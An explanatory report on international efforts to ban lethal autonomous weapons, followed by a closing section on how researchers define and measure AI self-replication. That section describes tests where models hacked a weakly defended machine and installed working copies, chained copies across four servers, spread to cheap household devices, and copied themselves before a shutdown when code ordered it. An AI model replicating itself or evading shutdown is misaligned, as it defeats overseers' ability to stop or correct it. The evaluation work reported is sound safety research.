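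The choice of definition also determines whether a ban would still be preventive. Under the American and Red Cross definitions, navies have used autonomous weapons since about 1980, when Phalanx entered service. Under China's definition, no autonomous weapons may exist yet. The weapons that campaigners fear most fall between these two cases. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), cites activists who believe that drones that can strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widely used.

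### Why autonomy is hard to mark off

A blinding laser is one kind of weapon, whereas autonomy is a capability that suitable sensors and software can give to almost any weapon, including drones, tanks, torpedoes and fixed guns. A treaty on autonomy would therefore affect most of what a modern army buys. The negotiators of the CCW's earlier protocols could count the mines or incendiary bombs in their arsenals that a new rule would affect. To make the same count for autonomy, negotiators would have to know which functions each weapon's computer performed.

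Those functions also come in degrees. One drone might only hold its position without help, while another might also follow a vehicle that its pilot has marked, and a third might suggest vehicles to mark. A more independent drone might attack unless the pilot vetoes its choice within a few seconds, and the most independent would attack without giving the pilot a veto. The last drone is clearly autonomous, unlike the first. But a pilot who has three seconds to approve each suggestion may do little more than press a button, even though every definition that depends on human intervention would count the approval as intervention.

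An army can move a weapon along this scale by changing only its software. If a drone can already recognise tanks and ask permission to attack them, a small change to its program may be enough to remove the request. The army could send that change to thousands of drones overnight and reverse it before an inspection. A treaty could ban the ability to operate without permission, as the expert group's wording suggests, but a software update could then make many remotely controlled drones break the ban. Negotiators would have to decide whether a weapon is "capable" of something it could do only after such an update.

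Outsiders would have trouble seeing any of this. A person watching a drone dive onto a truck cannot tell whether a pilot or a program chose the truck. Wreckage helps only sometimes. A munition with no radio receiver was not being steered by radio when it struck, but someone may have assigned its target before launch. The best evidence would be the software and the records of what the operator saw and did, but governments guard both closely. In September, Türkiye put on record that nothing in the group's report should require states to share source code or training data.

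The laser protocol also depends on inside evidence, but the purpose a laser was designed for seldom changes after it leaves the factory, whereas a drone's autonomy can change between flights.

### Meaningful human control

Many states and campaigners have tried to avoid these problems by describing what people must do. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Under this approach, a weapon is unacceptable when nobody adequately controls its attacks, however simple or advanced the machine is. A ban on weapons without such control would not require negotiators to agree on how much autonomy is too much.

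A rule about human control does not become outdated when someone invents a new sensor, and it addresses what critics of these weapons object to. It also sorts the examples more sensibly than most of the definitions do. A ship's crew has considerable control over a missile-defence gun that fires by itself, because they can switch it on for a few minutes at sea, where they know what is around them, and switch it off when an airliner approaches. Soldiers who lay a mine have almost no control over whom it kills five years later.

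The word "meaningful" is hard to define. Most versions require a person to understand how the weapon behaves, know enough about the place where it will be used, and have time to make a judgement. None of these requirements has an obvious minimum. For the drone that loses its radio link, control seems adequate if the pilot chose the vehicle ten seconds earlier. After ten minutes, the soldiers inside might have surrendered or a family might have climbed in. Reasonable governments could set different limits between those two times.

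The ICRC has tried to make the idea more concrete by proposing limits that could be written into orders or software. It would ban some autonomous weapons outright and restrict what types of target the others may attack, how long and over how large an area they may operate, and whether civilians may be present. A rule that a loitering munition may search for no more than thirty minutes, for example, would be easy to state, but checking compliance would require access to the munition or its records. A lack of human judgement would also be harder to prove than its presence, because an investigator would have to show that no one in the chain of command had exercised enough.

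The United States has preferred a different standard since 2012. Its directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise judgement when deciding to launch a weapon and have no control over it afterwards. The expert group's drafts combined the two ideas in a phrase about "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. Campaigners responded to the change by organising a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'", listed in UNODA's programme for the group's September 2026 meeting.

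States do not agree on what the compromise requires, either. Türkiye said that the report's references to control and judgement create no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Most supporters of meaningful human control would accept the second point, since even a rifle bullet is beyond control once fired. The first point matters more, because if the references add nothing to existing law, a state that already considers its weapons lawful does not have to change anything.

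### What governments wanted in 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the main dispute had moved from the definition to whether to negotiate at all. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had called for a legally binding agreement by 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of talks in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. On 22 October fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

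European governments were not unanimous. Britain did not back the statement and had argued earlier that existing law was sufficient. The British public may disagree. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of respondents supported an international agreement to control the use of AI weapons. Such polls show that people dislike the idea of these weapons, but not much about which ones they would give up.

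Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the November conference, suggested a slower timetable. His draft mandate provided for fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol in 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution did not say that the instrument must be legally binding. The vote also had no force in the CCW, which has only 128 parties, so dozens of the states that voted in favour could not take part in the CCW's decision.

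A count made halfway through the conference is a better measure of support for a treaty. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The campaign has an interest in a high number, but a Swiss news report quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) also puts it at nearly 100. The gap between 98 and 163 suggests that many governments would support negotiations but have not committed themselves to a treaty.

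Russia and the United States preferred open-ended "discussions" and voluntary guidelines. The United States largely wanted each state to impose its own controls in line with the law of war. In November, Russia went further and held up the whole conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. Delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

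China was not among the five states that voted against the October resolution. Its position has long been easier to reconcile with a treaty than the Russian or American one, because it accepts a ban in principle but defines the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, defined by much the same features it had listed in 2018, and "acceptable" ones, which remain under human control. A state can support such a ban and still develop nearly everything it wants.

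### The November mandate

The review conference met from 16 to 20 November and ran over into the early hours of the 21st. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states wanted the faster one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets and offered weaker alternatives. A sentence about the protocol's purpose now suggested that it would mostly clarify or codify existing law. Løvold describes the later changes to the text.

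| When | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on a protocol, then on an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then on one with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
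| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

By two in the morning, the majority had given up on a treaty, and the text no longer said that the outcome would be binding. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", though the latter words appear in the CCW's full title. Both were removed, and the conference ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

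The mandate gives the expert group until 2028 to produce the instrument but does not settle whether it will be legally binding. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the conference left the group to recommend an answer. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) also reports that countries have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional. Because the group works by consensus, Russia or the United States can block a recommendation for a binding protocol, and a state that wants a treaty can block one for voluntary guidelines.

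Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, welcomed the mandate as a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. It goes further than the 2023 mandate because the group must now draft an instrument rather than just the elements of one. But the new mandate, like the earlier one, leaves the legal nature of the result open, even after three years of drafting.

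## Why lasers were banned and autonomy was not

The CCW considered both blinding lasers and autonomous weapons under the same consensus rule, so scholars and campaigners have looked for other explanations for the different results. Lasers may have been easier to define, less useful to armies, or easier to replace. Anyone can picture blindness, whereas autonomous weapons kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. The one government that opposed any protocol on lasers also changed its mind in 1995. Nearly all of this was true of lasers at once, so working out which explanation matters most requires comparing them with other weapons.

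### The case for lasers as a model

In its 2015 memorandum, Human Rights Watch identified five concerns that delegates had raised about lasers and critics were raising about autonomous weapons. Both kinds of weapon seemed to offend the principles of humanity in the Martens clause, to threaten civilians, and to be likely to spread to governments and armed groups that ignore the law. In both cases, lawyers disagreed about whether existing law was enough, and governments feared that a ban would restrict useful technology. Human Rights Watch argues that states resolved these difficulties for lasers and could do the same for autonomous weapons.

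Human Rights Watch believes the likely spread of blinding lasers helped persuade armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did. Experts at a 1991 ICRC meeting had estimated that rich countries would have such lasers to themselves for twenty or thirty years at most, and the ICRC told the 1995 conference that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, warning in an open letter that these would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no expensive or rare materials.

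The evidence about civilians is weaker. Human Rights Watch quotes several delegations that hoped the 1995 conference would protect civilians, but the conference was mainly about landmines. Human Rights Watch acknowledges in a footnote that one of these statements, by Mexico, referred to both mines and lasers. The argument that led to the adoption of the laser protocol was mostly about injuries to soldiers.

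Human Rights Watch also accepts that blinding lasers are one type of weapon while autonomous weapons are a broad class, and that lasers would not have transformed warfare as autonomous weapons might. It concludes that these differences make a ban on autonomous weapons even more urgent. But armies will be less willing to give up a weapon the more it could change warfare.

### Crootof's twelve conditions

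The legal scholar Crootof (2015) had already compared attempts to restrict nine kinds of weapons and warfare, from crossbows to blinding lasers, and found eight traits that successful bans share. After Human Rights Watch published its memorandum, she combined her list with one by Watts to produce twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), she found that autonomous weapons met only one of them, an active civil society campaign. The table groups the conditions by subject.

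| Subject | A ban is more likely to succeed if | Crootof's view of autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The weapon is ineffective, other means can do the same job, armies have not adopted it, and it is unlikely to disrupt society or military power | Uniquely effective at some tasks, already in use and potentially disruptive |
| Familiarity | The weapon is not novel, and states have regulated it or similar weapons before | Novel, with no related rules |
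| Harm | The weapon causes superfluous injury or is inherently indiscriminate | Neither is necessarily true |
| Politics | The weapon is notorious enough to inspire a campaign, and enough states are committed to a ban | A strong campaign, but little interest from most states that develop the weapons |
| The ban itself | Its scope is clear and narrow, and others can identify violations | Unclear scope, and violations that would be very hard to identify |

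Crootof and Human Rights Watch disagree partly about whether fully autonomous weapons exist. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that they did not exist yet. Crootof counts any weapon that can select and attack targets independently, and argues that armed forces were already using such weapons lawfully. In her view, a ban would not be preventive, because it would take away weapons that armies already had. She also argues that violations would be hard to detect, and gives the example of the SGR-A1, a South Korean robotic sentry. Published reports conflict about how much it can do without a person.

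Her list is a useful guide to the obstacles, but the score of one out of twelve means less than it seems. Crootof notes that she has not discussed how to weight the conditions, and a single decisive one could outweigh the other eleven. One condition, sufficient commitment by states, explains little, because states committed to a ban have already been persuaded.

Scholars also disagree about whether novelty makes a weapon harder to ban. Crootof thinks a ban is more likely if a weapon is not novel, because states then understand what they are giving up. Watts reports mixed evidence but finds that armies readily accept weapons that develop from familiar ones, and that weapons without predecessors, such as poison gas, are more likely to be suppressed. On his account, the novelty of autonomous weapons might make them easier to ban.

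### How useful the weapon is

Watts distinguishes weapons that tolerate regulation from weapons that resist it. He examines six qualities: a weapon's effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armies have deployed it, whether military doctors can treat the wounds, how far it would disrupt the balance of power, and how notorious it is. He suggests that effectiveness may matter most. A weapon can be effective because it reaches targets that other weapons cannot, or because it can decide a battle or war.

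If a horrifying injury were enough to get a weapon banned, states would probably have banned napalm before lasers. Severe burns are at least as easy to picture as blindness, and by the early 1970s many states wanted to ban incendiary weapons, such as napalm and flamethrowers. But these weapons have military value because fire can reach soldiers in bunkers and caves, around corners that stop bullets. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons restricts their use near civilians and leaves them legal against soldiers elsewhere. Unlike fire, a laser travels in a straight line, and Watts sees no targets that only a laser could reach.

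The injury that blinding lasers cause still helped the campaign against them, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have no comparable injury to point to. As Crootof observes, a bullet fired by a robotic sentry does the same damage as one fired by a human sentry.

*Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2021) applied Watts's six criteria to autonomous weapons. Reeves, Alcala and McCarthy, who taught law at the US Military Academy, expected such weapons to react faster than people, operate for long periods and keep working when an enemy disrupts communications. They thought these advantages would discourage states from accepting limits. Notoriety was the criterion most favourable to regulation. In a 2018 poll across 26 countries, 61 per cent of respondents opposed using autonomous weapons. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz has found that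 Americans become more supportive when they learn that the weapons would protect US troops.

Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, similarly found some signs that states might tolerate regulation, but stronger signs of resistance, especially because nobody yet knew how effective the weapons would be. Uncertainty about a weapon's value might make it easier to give up, but it can also make states want to wait. In 1899, for that reason, they banned dropping bombs from balloons for only five years. In contrast, American officers had by 1995 seen enough of blinding lasers to form a low opinion of them.

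What a military loses by giving up a weapon also depends on what it can use instead. Crootof notes that dazzlers can often do the job of a blinding laser. A remotely piloted drone can replace an autonomous one for many purposes, unless an enemy jams its radio link. But no human gunner can react as fast as the computer that controls a ship's missile defences. A military would therefore lose little by giving up autonomy for some tasks and a great deal for others.

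States also care more about verifying a ban when the weapon has more military value. The laser protocol has no inspections, and governments accepted this partly because a rival that cheated would gain little. Reeves and colleagues expect the United States to resist limits on autonomous weapons, particularly if it believes its adversaries would violate them. If secret cheating could decide a battle, states have a serious reason to refuse a ban without inspections.

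### Landmines as a test

The case of landmines suggests that a clear definition is not enough to secure a ban. States had little difficulty defining an anti-personnel mine, yet the conference that adopted the laser protocol in 1995 deadlocked over mines.

Public pressure cannot explain this difference either. Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) credits civil society as the driving force behind the bans on both blinding lasers and mines. But the campaign against mines, which eventually included more than a thousand organisations, was much larger, and it did not achieve a ban at the 1995 conference that banned blinding lasers. Rosert and Sauer's *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020) describes the campaign against lasers as less concerted than those against mines and autonomous weapons.

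Armies already had mines and relied on them. Watts explains that a minefield slows attacking troops and steers them to places where defenders can shoot at them, so fewer soldiers can hold a long front. Blinding lasers did nothing as important for any army.

States banned anti-personnel mines two years later, under different rules. Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one outside the CCW. Rosert and Sauer explain that a two-thirds majority could decide disputed points and only states that explicitly supported a ban had full voting rights. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States took part, tried to weaken the text and did not join. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

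The main change between 1995 and 1997 was that the states most attached to mines could no longer block the text. Mines were no easier to define. Campaigners had also used studies to persuade governments that mines had little offensive value and rarely affected the outcome of a conflict. Rosert and Sauer write that this research disproved the military usefulness of mines, but that claim now looks too strong.

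In 2025 and 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the mine ban treaty. All five border Russia, and after it invaded Ukraine they wanted every means of defending their frontiers. Watts describes how mines help a small force hold a long front. The treaty's definition of a mine had not changed since these countries joined, but they now thought they needed the weapon. The great majority of parties stayed, although few of them faced a similar threat.

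The landmine treaty therefore supports the view that military value matters more than a clear definition, both for winning agreement and for keeping it. But it also shows that many states will give up a weapon their armies own and use. Watts concludes that persistent campaigning can overcome the usual resistance to banning an effective and widely deployed weapon.

### Whether the definition came before the agreement

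Crootof gives three reasons why a precise ban is more likely to work. Governments know what they are giving up when they join, they know which research would be a waste of money, and they can usually recognise violations by others. These are good reasons to make a treaty precise, but they do not show that precision led governments to agree to the laser ban.

Britain and the United States objected mainly to how much the broader drafts of 1994 covered. The wording of those drafts was fairly clear. The ICRC's proposal to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, for example, was about as easy to understand as the final ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind. It would have been easier to apply in some cases, because an investigator would not have needed to know what a laser's designers intended.

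The protocol's definition was narrow because powerful states limited it to what they were willing to give up. Its core came from the Pentagon's own statement of those limits. Rosert and Sauer conclude that the American position prevailed over proposals to prohibit blinding itself. Watts attributes the protocol's success partly to wording that did not restrict other military uses of lasers.

Some of that narrowing made the ban less precise, as the dispute about soldiers looking through binoculars shows. A negotiator who cared only about clarity would probably not have limited the ban to "unenhanced vision".

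Still, the technology itself affected how far states could narrow the ban without making it pointless. The protocol exempted rangefinders and other useful lasers but still covered a weapon like Norinco's ZM-87, the kind that had alarmed people. Crootof doubts that a similar compromise is possible for autonomous weapons. If a treaty covers only extremely autonomous machines, states may sign it but will remain free to use most weapons that choose their own targets. If it covers less autonomous machines, states will refuse to give up technology they think they need.

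China's 2018 definition sets a very high threshold. Crootof, citing Nicholas Marsh, raises another problem with such definitions. Campaigners object to autonomous weapons because machines cannot make moral judgements as people do, but a treaty that defined autonomy as human-level reasoning would ban only machines that presumably could.

A treaty could instead single out particular uses, such as autonomous attacks on people, as the ICRC has proposed. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, likewise consider a ban on all military uses of AI infeasible but think arms control may be possible in specific cases. Negotiators would still have to find a use worrying enough to ban and unimportant enough for the main military powers to give up.

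The events of 2026 are also evidence against the idea that a definition leads to agreement. In 2021, Reeves and colleagues wrote that meaningful regulation would be impossible without a shared understanding of the technology. The CCW's expert group agreed on a description of autonomous weapons in September 2026, but eleven weeks later Russia still would not accept the word "negotiate". This evidence is imperfect, because delegates accepted the description knowing it did not ban anything. They might have argued much longer over the same words in a treaty.

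### The American change of mind

The most immediate reason for the laser protocol is that the United States, which could have blocked the text, reversed its position in September 1995. But this reason depends on the other explanations, because the Pentagon might not have given way so quickly if more senior officers had wanted the weapon.

A change in US policy would not be enough to secure a ban on autonomous weapons, because Russia could still block a treaty in the CCW. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports a ban, complained in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the United States and Russia had joined forces to prevent any discussion of a binding agreement. In 2021 the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. Casey-Maslen (2021), in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thought a ban was bound to fail because most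 major military powers were determined to deploy the weapons.

### A duty to keep human control

Rosert and Sauer argue that campaigners against autonomous weapons relied too much on methods that had worked against mines and lasers. Campaigners against those weapons could point to a recognisable object and a characteristic injury, but a campaign against autonomy has neither. The argument that machines cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers may also weaken as the technology improves.

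They therefore advise campaigners to argue that leaving life-and-death decisions to machines violates human dignity. They propose a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, rather than a ban on a category of weapons. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, acknowledges that such a duty and a ban could be seen as two aspects of the same thing, but considers them different approaches to the problem.

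A duty strict enough to stop a drone from finding and attacking a new target by itself after losing contact with its pilot would take away the same ability from an army as a ban. A looser duty would be easier to accept, but states could then interpret it as requiring nothing new, as Türkiye did with the expert group's wording in September 2026.

Another option is to permit autonomous weapons but restrict how armies use them. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Lewis, 2015) proposes rules based on the CCW's amended protocol on mines, adopted in 1996. That protocol shows that states can agree by consensus to restrict a weapon they want to keep. It also disappointed supporters of a total ban so much that they then negotiated the Ottawa treaty.

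The CCW does not require consensus, so Rosert and Sauer suggest that its members decide by majority vote rather than leave it in the same way. In 2020 they considered a separate treaty process premature because only thirty of the CCW's members supported a ban and no influential state was leading the effort. They cited research suggesting that a new rule begins to spread quickly once about a third of all states, including important ones, support it.

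Support for a binding instrument has since grown to about half of the world's states, by Stop Killer Robots' count, and France, Germany and Italy now want negotiations. A treaty outside the CCW is therefore more realistic than it was in 2020, although states that support negotiations may not offer to lead them.

Neither a vote within the CCW nor a separate treaty would bind states that refuse to join. Supporters could agree to give up certain autonomous weapons and hope that the resulting stigma influenced others. Rosert and Sauer believe that the Ottawa treaty has had this effect on some states outside it. But states have also left that treaty, which suggests that members of an agreement on autonomous weapons might leave if they came to fear an enemy that had kept the weapons.

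### What so few cases can show

Crootof lists twelve conditions, but her historical survey covers only nine kinds of weapons and warfare, too few to establish which conditions matter. A different list could fit the same history equally well. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their comparison of three campaigns cannot rank the causes of success either. Watts adds that politics, timing and even the personalities involved may matter more than the weapon itself.

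A few cases are useful mainly for testing a general rule, because one clear exception can disprove it. The 1995 deadlock over mines shows that an easily defined weapon and a large campaign are not enough to produce a ban by consensus. Incendiary weapons show that a horrifying injury is not enough either. The Ottawa treaty disproves the claim that states never ban weapons they already use.

Even these tests depend on how scholars judge a weapon's value. Crootof describes chemical weapons as useful in many situations and treats the ban on them as an exception to the rule that states keep effective weapons. Watts thinks chemical weapons were never very effective and treats the ban as support for that rule. Both wrote long after the ban, when it is easy to assume that states gave up a weapon because it was not worth much.

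This problem affects the evidence about lasers less, because officers' low opinion of the weapon was on record before the ban. Judgements about autonomous weapons rely more on forecasts, and some of the expected advantages may disappear under jamming, in bad weather or against a clever enemy.

If Crootof is right that chemical weapons were useful, they are a more encouraging precedent for banning autonomous weapons than lasers are. States agreed to give up chemical weapons completely in 1993, although some armies still held large stocks. But by then governments had restricted the use of gas for most of a century, and the new convention let inspectors visit chemical plants. The software of autonomous weapons would be much harder to inspect.

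## Autonomous replication: what it is and how it is measured

Autonomous replication, like autonomy in a weapon, is an ability that software can have to varying degrees. Some people want governments to prohibit it, so it is important to know what counts as having it and which models do. Researchers began testing for it in 2023, when the best models could do only scattered parts of the task. By 2026, several models could break into a poorly protected test machine and set up a working AI model there.

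### The links in the chain

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a large file of numbers that its developer sets during training. A computer needs one program to run the weights and another, often called a harness, to turn the model's text into commands. A working copy on another machine needs all three.

The system must first get access to a computer to run on. Large models need expensive chips and a lot of memory, so most computers can't run them. The system can rent a suitable computer, which takes money and usually an account with a cloud company, or break into one. Renting also exposes it to identity checks and to billing departments that might notice unusual activity.

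The agent must then copy its weights. This is easy for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on servers they control, and users reach those models over the internet. An agent that copied only its harness would still depend on the company's server. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) points out that the original and the copy would both stop if the company shut that server down.

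Once the files are in place, the system has to start the copy and check that it responds. Finally, the copy has to keep running, since one that lasts an hour is a much smaller problem than one that lasts a year. It has to continue after the machine restarts, when the server rent is due, and when the owner notices that the computer has slowed down.

### Why some people fear it

A company that discovers a dangerous fault in its model can normally switch it off, but not if copies are running on computers the company does not know about. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the safety group Palisade Research, warned in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that soon nobody may be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of machines.

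The possible number of copies is also part of the fear. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) argue that developers would have to consider what a model could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies might earn money to pay for more copies, or train more capable successors. Even simple crimes such as blackmail could do great harm on that scale.

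These outcomes require much more than copying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that to escape human control, a system would have to combine several abilities in sequence and over long periods. In February 2026, it judged that current systems could not do this reliably. The main concerns about replication are therefore what it would make possible and how hard it would be to undo.

### What counts as replication

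Kinniment and her colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, call a system capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the extent that it can make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install itself on new systems and improve itself, and switch strategies when one fails. The capability is therefore a matter of degree. The definition doesn't require a model to steal its own weights, because they might already be available to it through theft or a leak.

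The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes self-replication as models creating new copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". The institute's tests, however, measure whether a model can do the tasks that replication requires, so a model could get a perfect score and still never try to replicate unprompted.

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, require much less. Under their definition, a running AI system must create another system without human help. The new system must have the same functions, be separate from the original and keep running, but it may be on the same computer.

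Applied to the same four cases, these definitions give different answers.

| Case | METR | UK institute | Fudan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model, told to copy itself, starts a second copy on the same computer | Shows a small part of the ability | No, because someone asked | Yes |
| A model, told to spread, breaks into another computer and installs itself | Shows part of the ability | No, because someone asked | Yes |
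| A model breaks into a computer and installs a different company's model | Shows part of the ability | No | No |
| A model, unasked, earns money, rents a server and starts a copy there | Shows most of the ability | Yes | Yes |

The Fudan definition is the easiest to apply, since an observer only has to check whether a second copy is running. However, it also covers ordinary operations, because any company that serves a model to many customers runs many copies of it, and a short script can start another. METR's definition is closer to what people fear but has no clear point at which a model qualifies.

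### Tests from 2023 to 2025

METR's first evaluation used twelve tasks and four agents, three built on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to setting up an open-source model on a rented server. Staff overrode the agents' refusals because the aim was to measure ability, not willingness. In 48 runs, the agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent took more than a hundred actions in a simulated phishing attack but researched a stranger with the same name as the target.

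Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks easier than real replication, so failure was good evidence that the agents could not replicate, but success would have been much weaker evidence that they could. They cautioned that their tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models, or in the same models after further training.

Tests by AI companies the following year gave similar results. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, its 2024 model, scored 0 per cent on replication tasks in 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps.

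The Fudan results of December 2024 seemed to break sharply with this record. Pan and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, both weaker than the leading American models. The researchers told each model to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten.

Most of the difference came from the set-up. The models started in a folder that held their own weights and harness, on a machine they had permission to use and that was powerful enough to run two copies. They did not have to find money, a computer or a way past any security. The ten-trial figures come from a single machine, although in earlier trials by Pan and colleagues a model copied itself from one computer to another on a local network. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov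 and colleagues, 2026) also points out that earlier replication studies gave the agent access to the target from the start.

The Fudan study shows that these models could copy themselves and start the copies, sometimes in more than thirty steps. In three trials Llama did not work out how to replicate, and in some failed attempts it set up a dummy server as the copy's "brain". In another failure, a system shut down the server running its own model. Pan and colleagues also got a system to copy itself just before a shutdown, but they had inserted code that ordered it to do so. That experiment is evidence about what a malicious person could arrange, but it does not show whether the model would try to survive without that order.

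The group then tested more models, and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that 11 of 32 systems replicated themselves. If making a copy on a machine already prepared for it counts as replication, the ability was fairly common by early 2025.

RepliBench, the UK institute's set of twenty evaluations, returned to METR's approach of testing many separate skills. Its tasks fall into four domains: obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto that computing power and persisting there. They include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. On eleven of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

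The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and remaining installed. Much weaker models installed copies easily in the Fudan tests, but on a machine that was ready to receive them. The UK AI Security Institute warned that its tasks were simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

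Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), reduces five tasks to a single replication score. This makes models easy to rank, but a model that cannot obtain a computer could score about the same as one that cannot keep a copy running, though the two would need different safeguards.

### The results of 2026

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published tests that combined hacking and copying in one task. They told an agent to break into a second computer and set up a complete working model there. A run succeeded if the new model answered requests. The target computer had one easily exploited weakness and no further defences.

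| Model | Release | Runs without a refusal | Working copy | Weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 47 | 19% | Its own |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 48 | 33% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% | Qwen's |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% | Qwen's |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% | Qwen's |
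| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% | Qwen's |

Claude's score rose from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months, but it measures how well Claude could break into a machine and install a model. Claude had no access to its own weights, so the score doesn't show how well it could copy itself. The Qwen models scored lower, but their results are closer to full replication. Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that ran on a single high-end chip, did better than the larger Qwen model.

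Air and colleagues then set up a chain of four rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave a single instruction to a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on the first computer. It broke into the second and started a copy of itself there, which did the same to the third, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The sequence took two hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. The model succeeded in one of three attempts against the easiest target, and at that rate three successes in a row would happen only about once in 27 attempts, so the demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but not that it would usually succeed.

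Security specialists objected that the tests were too easy. Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted by Futurism, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Another expert, Watkins, noted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that large models are awkward to move. Hundreds of gigabytes crossing a monitored network would probably attract attention.

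Anthropic's tests of October 2026 are relevant to the objection about size. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether small models could spread across cheap household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. One small model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. It had nine billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), while large commercial models may have trillions.

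To see how little hardware a model could run on, the researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across fifteen Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. A token is a word or part of one, so a 100-token reply would take more than four minutes. A replicator this slow could still be a nuisance if nobody noticed it.

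In a separate test of spreading, the researchers placed an agent on one of eight simulated Android devices and told it to reach the others and set up a working model on each. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. The smaller models could do individual steps but failed to combine them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, the smaller models' success at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later generations.

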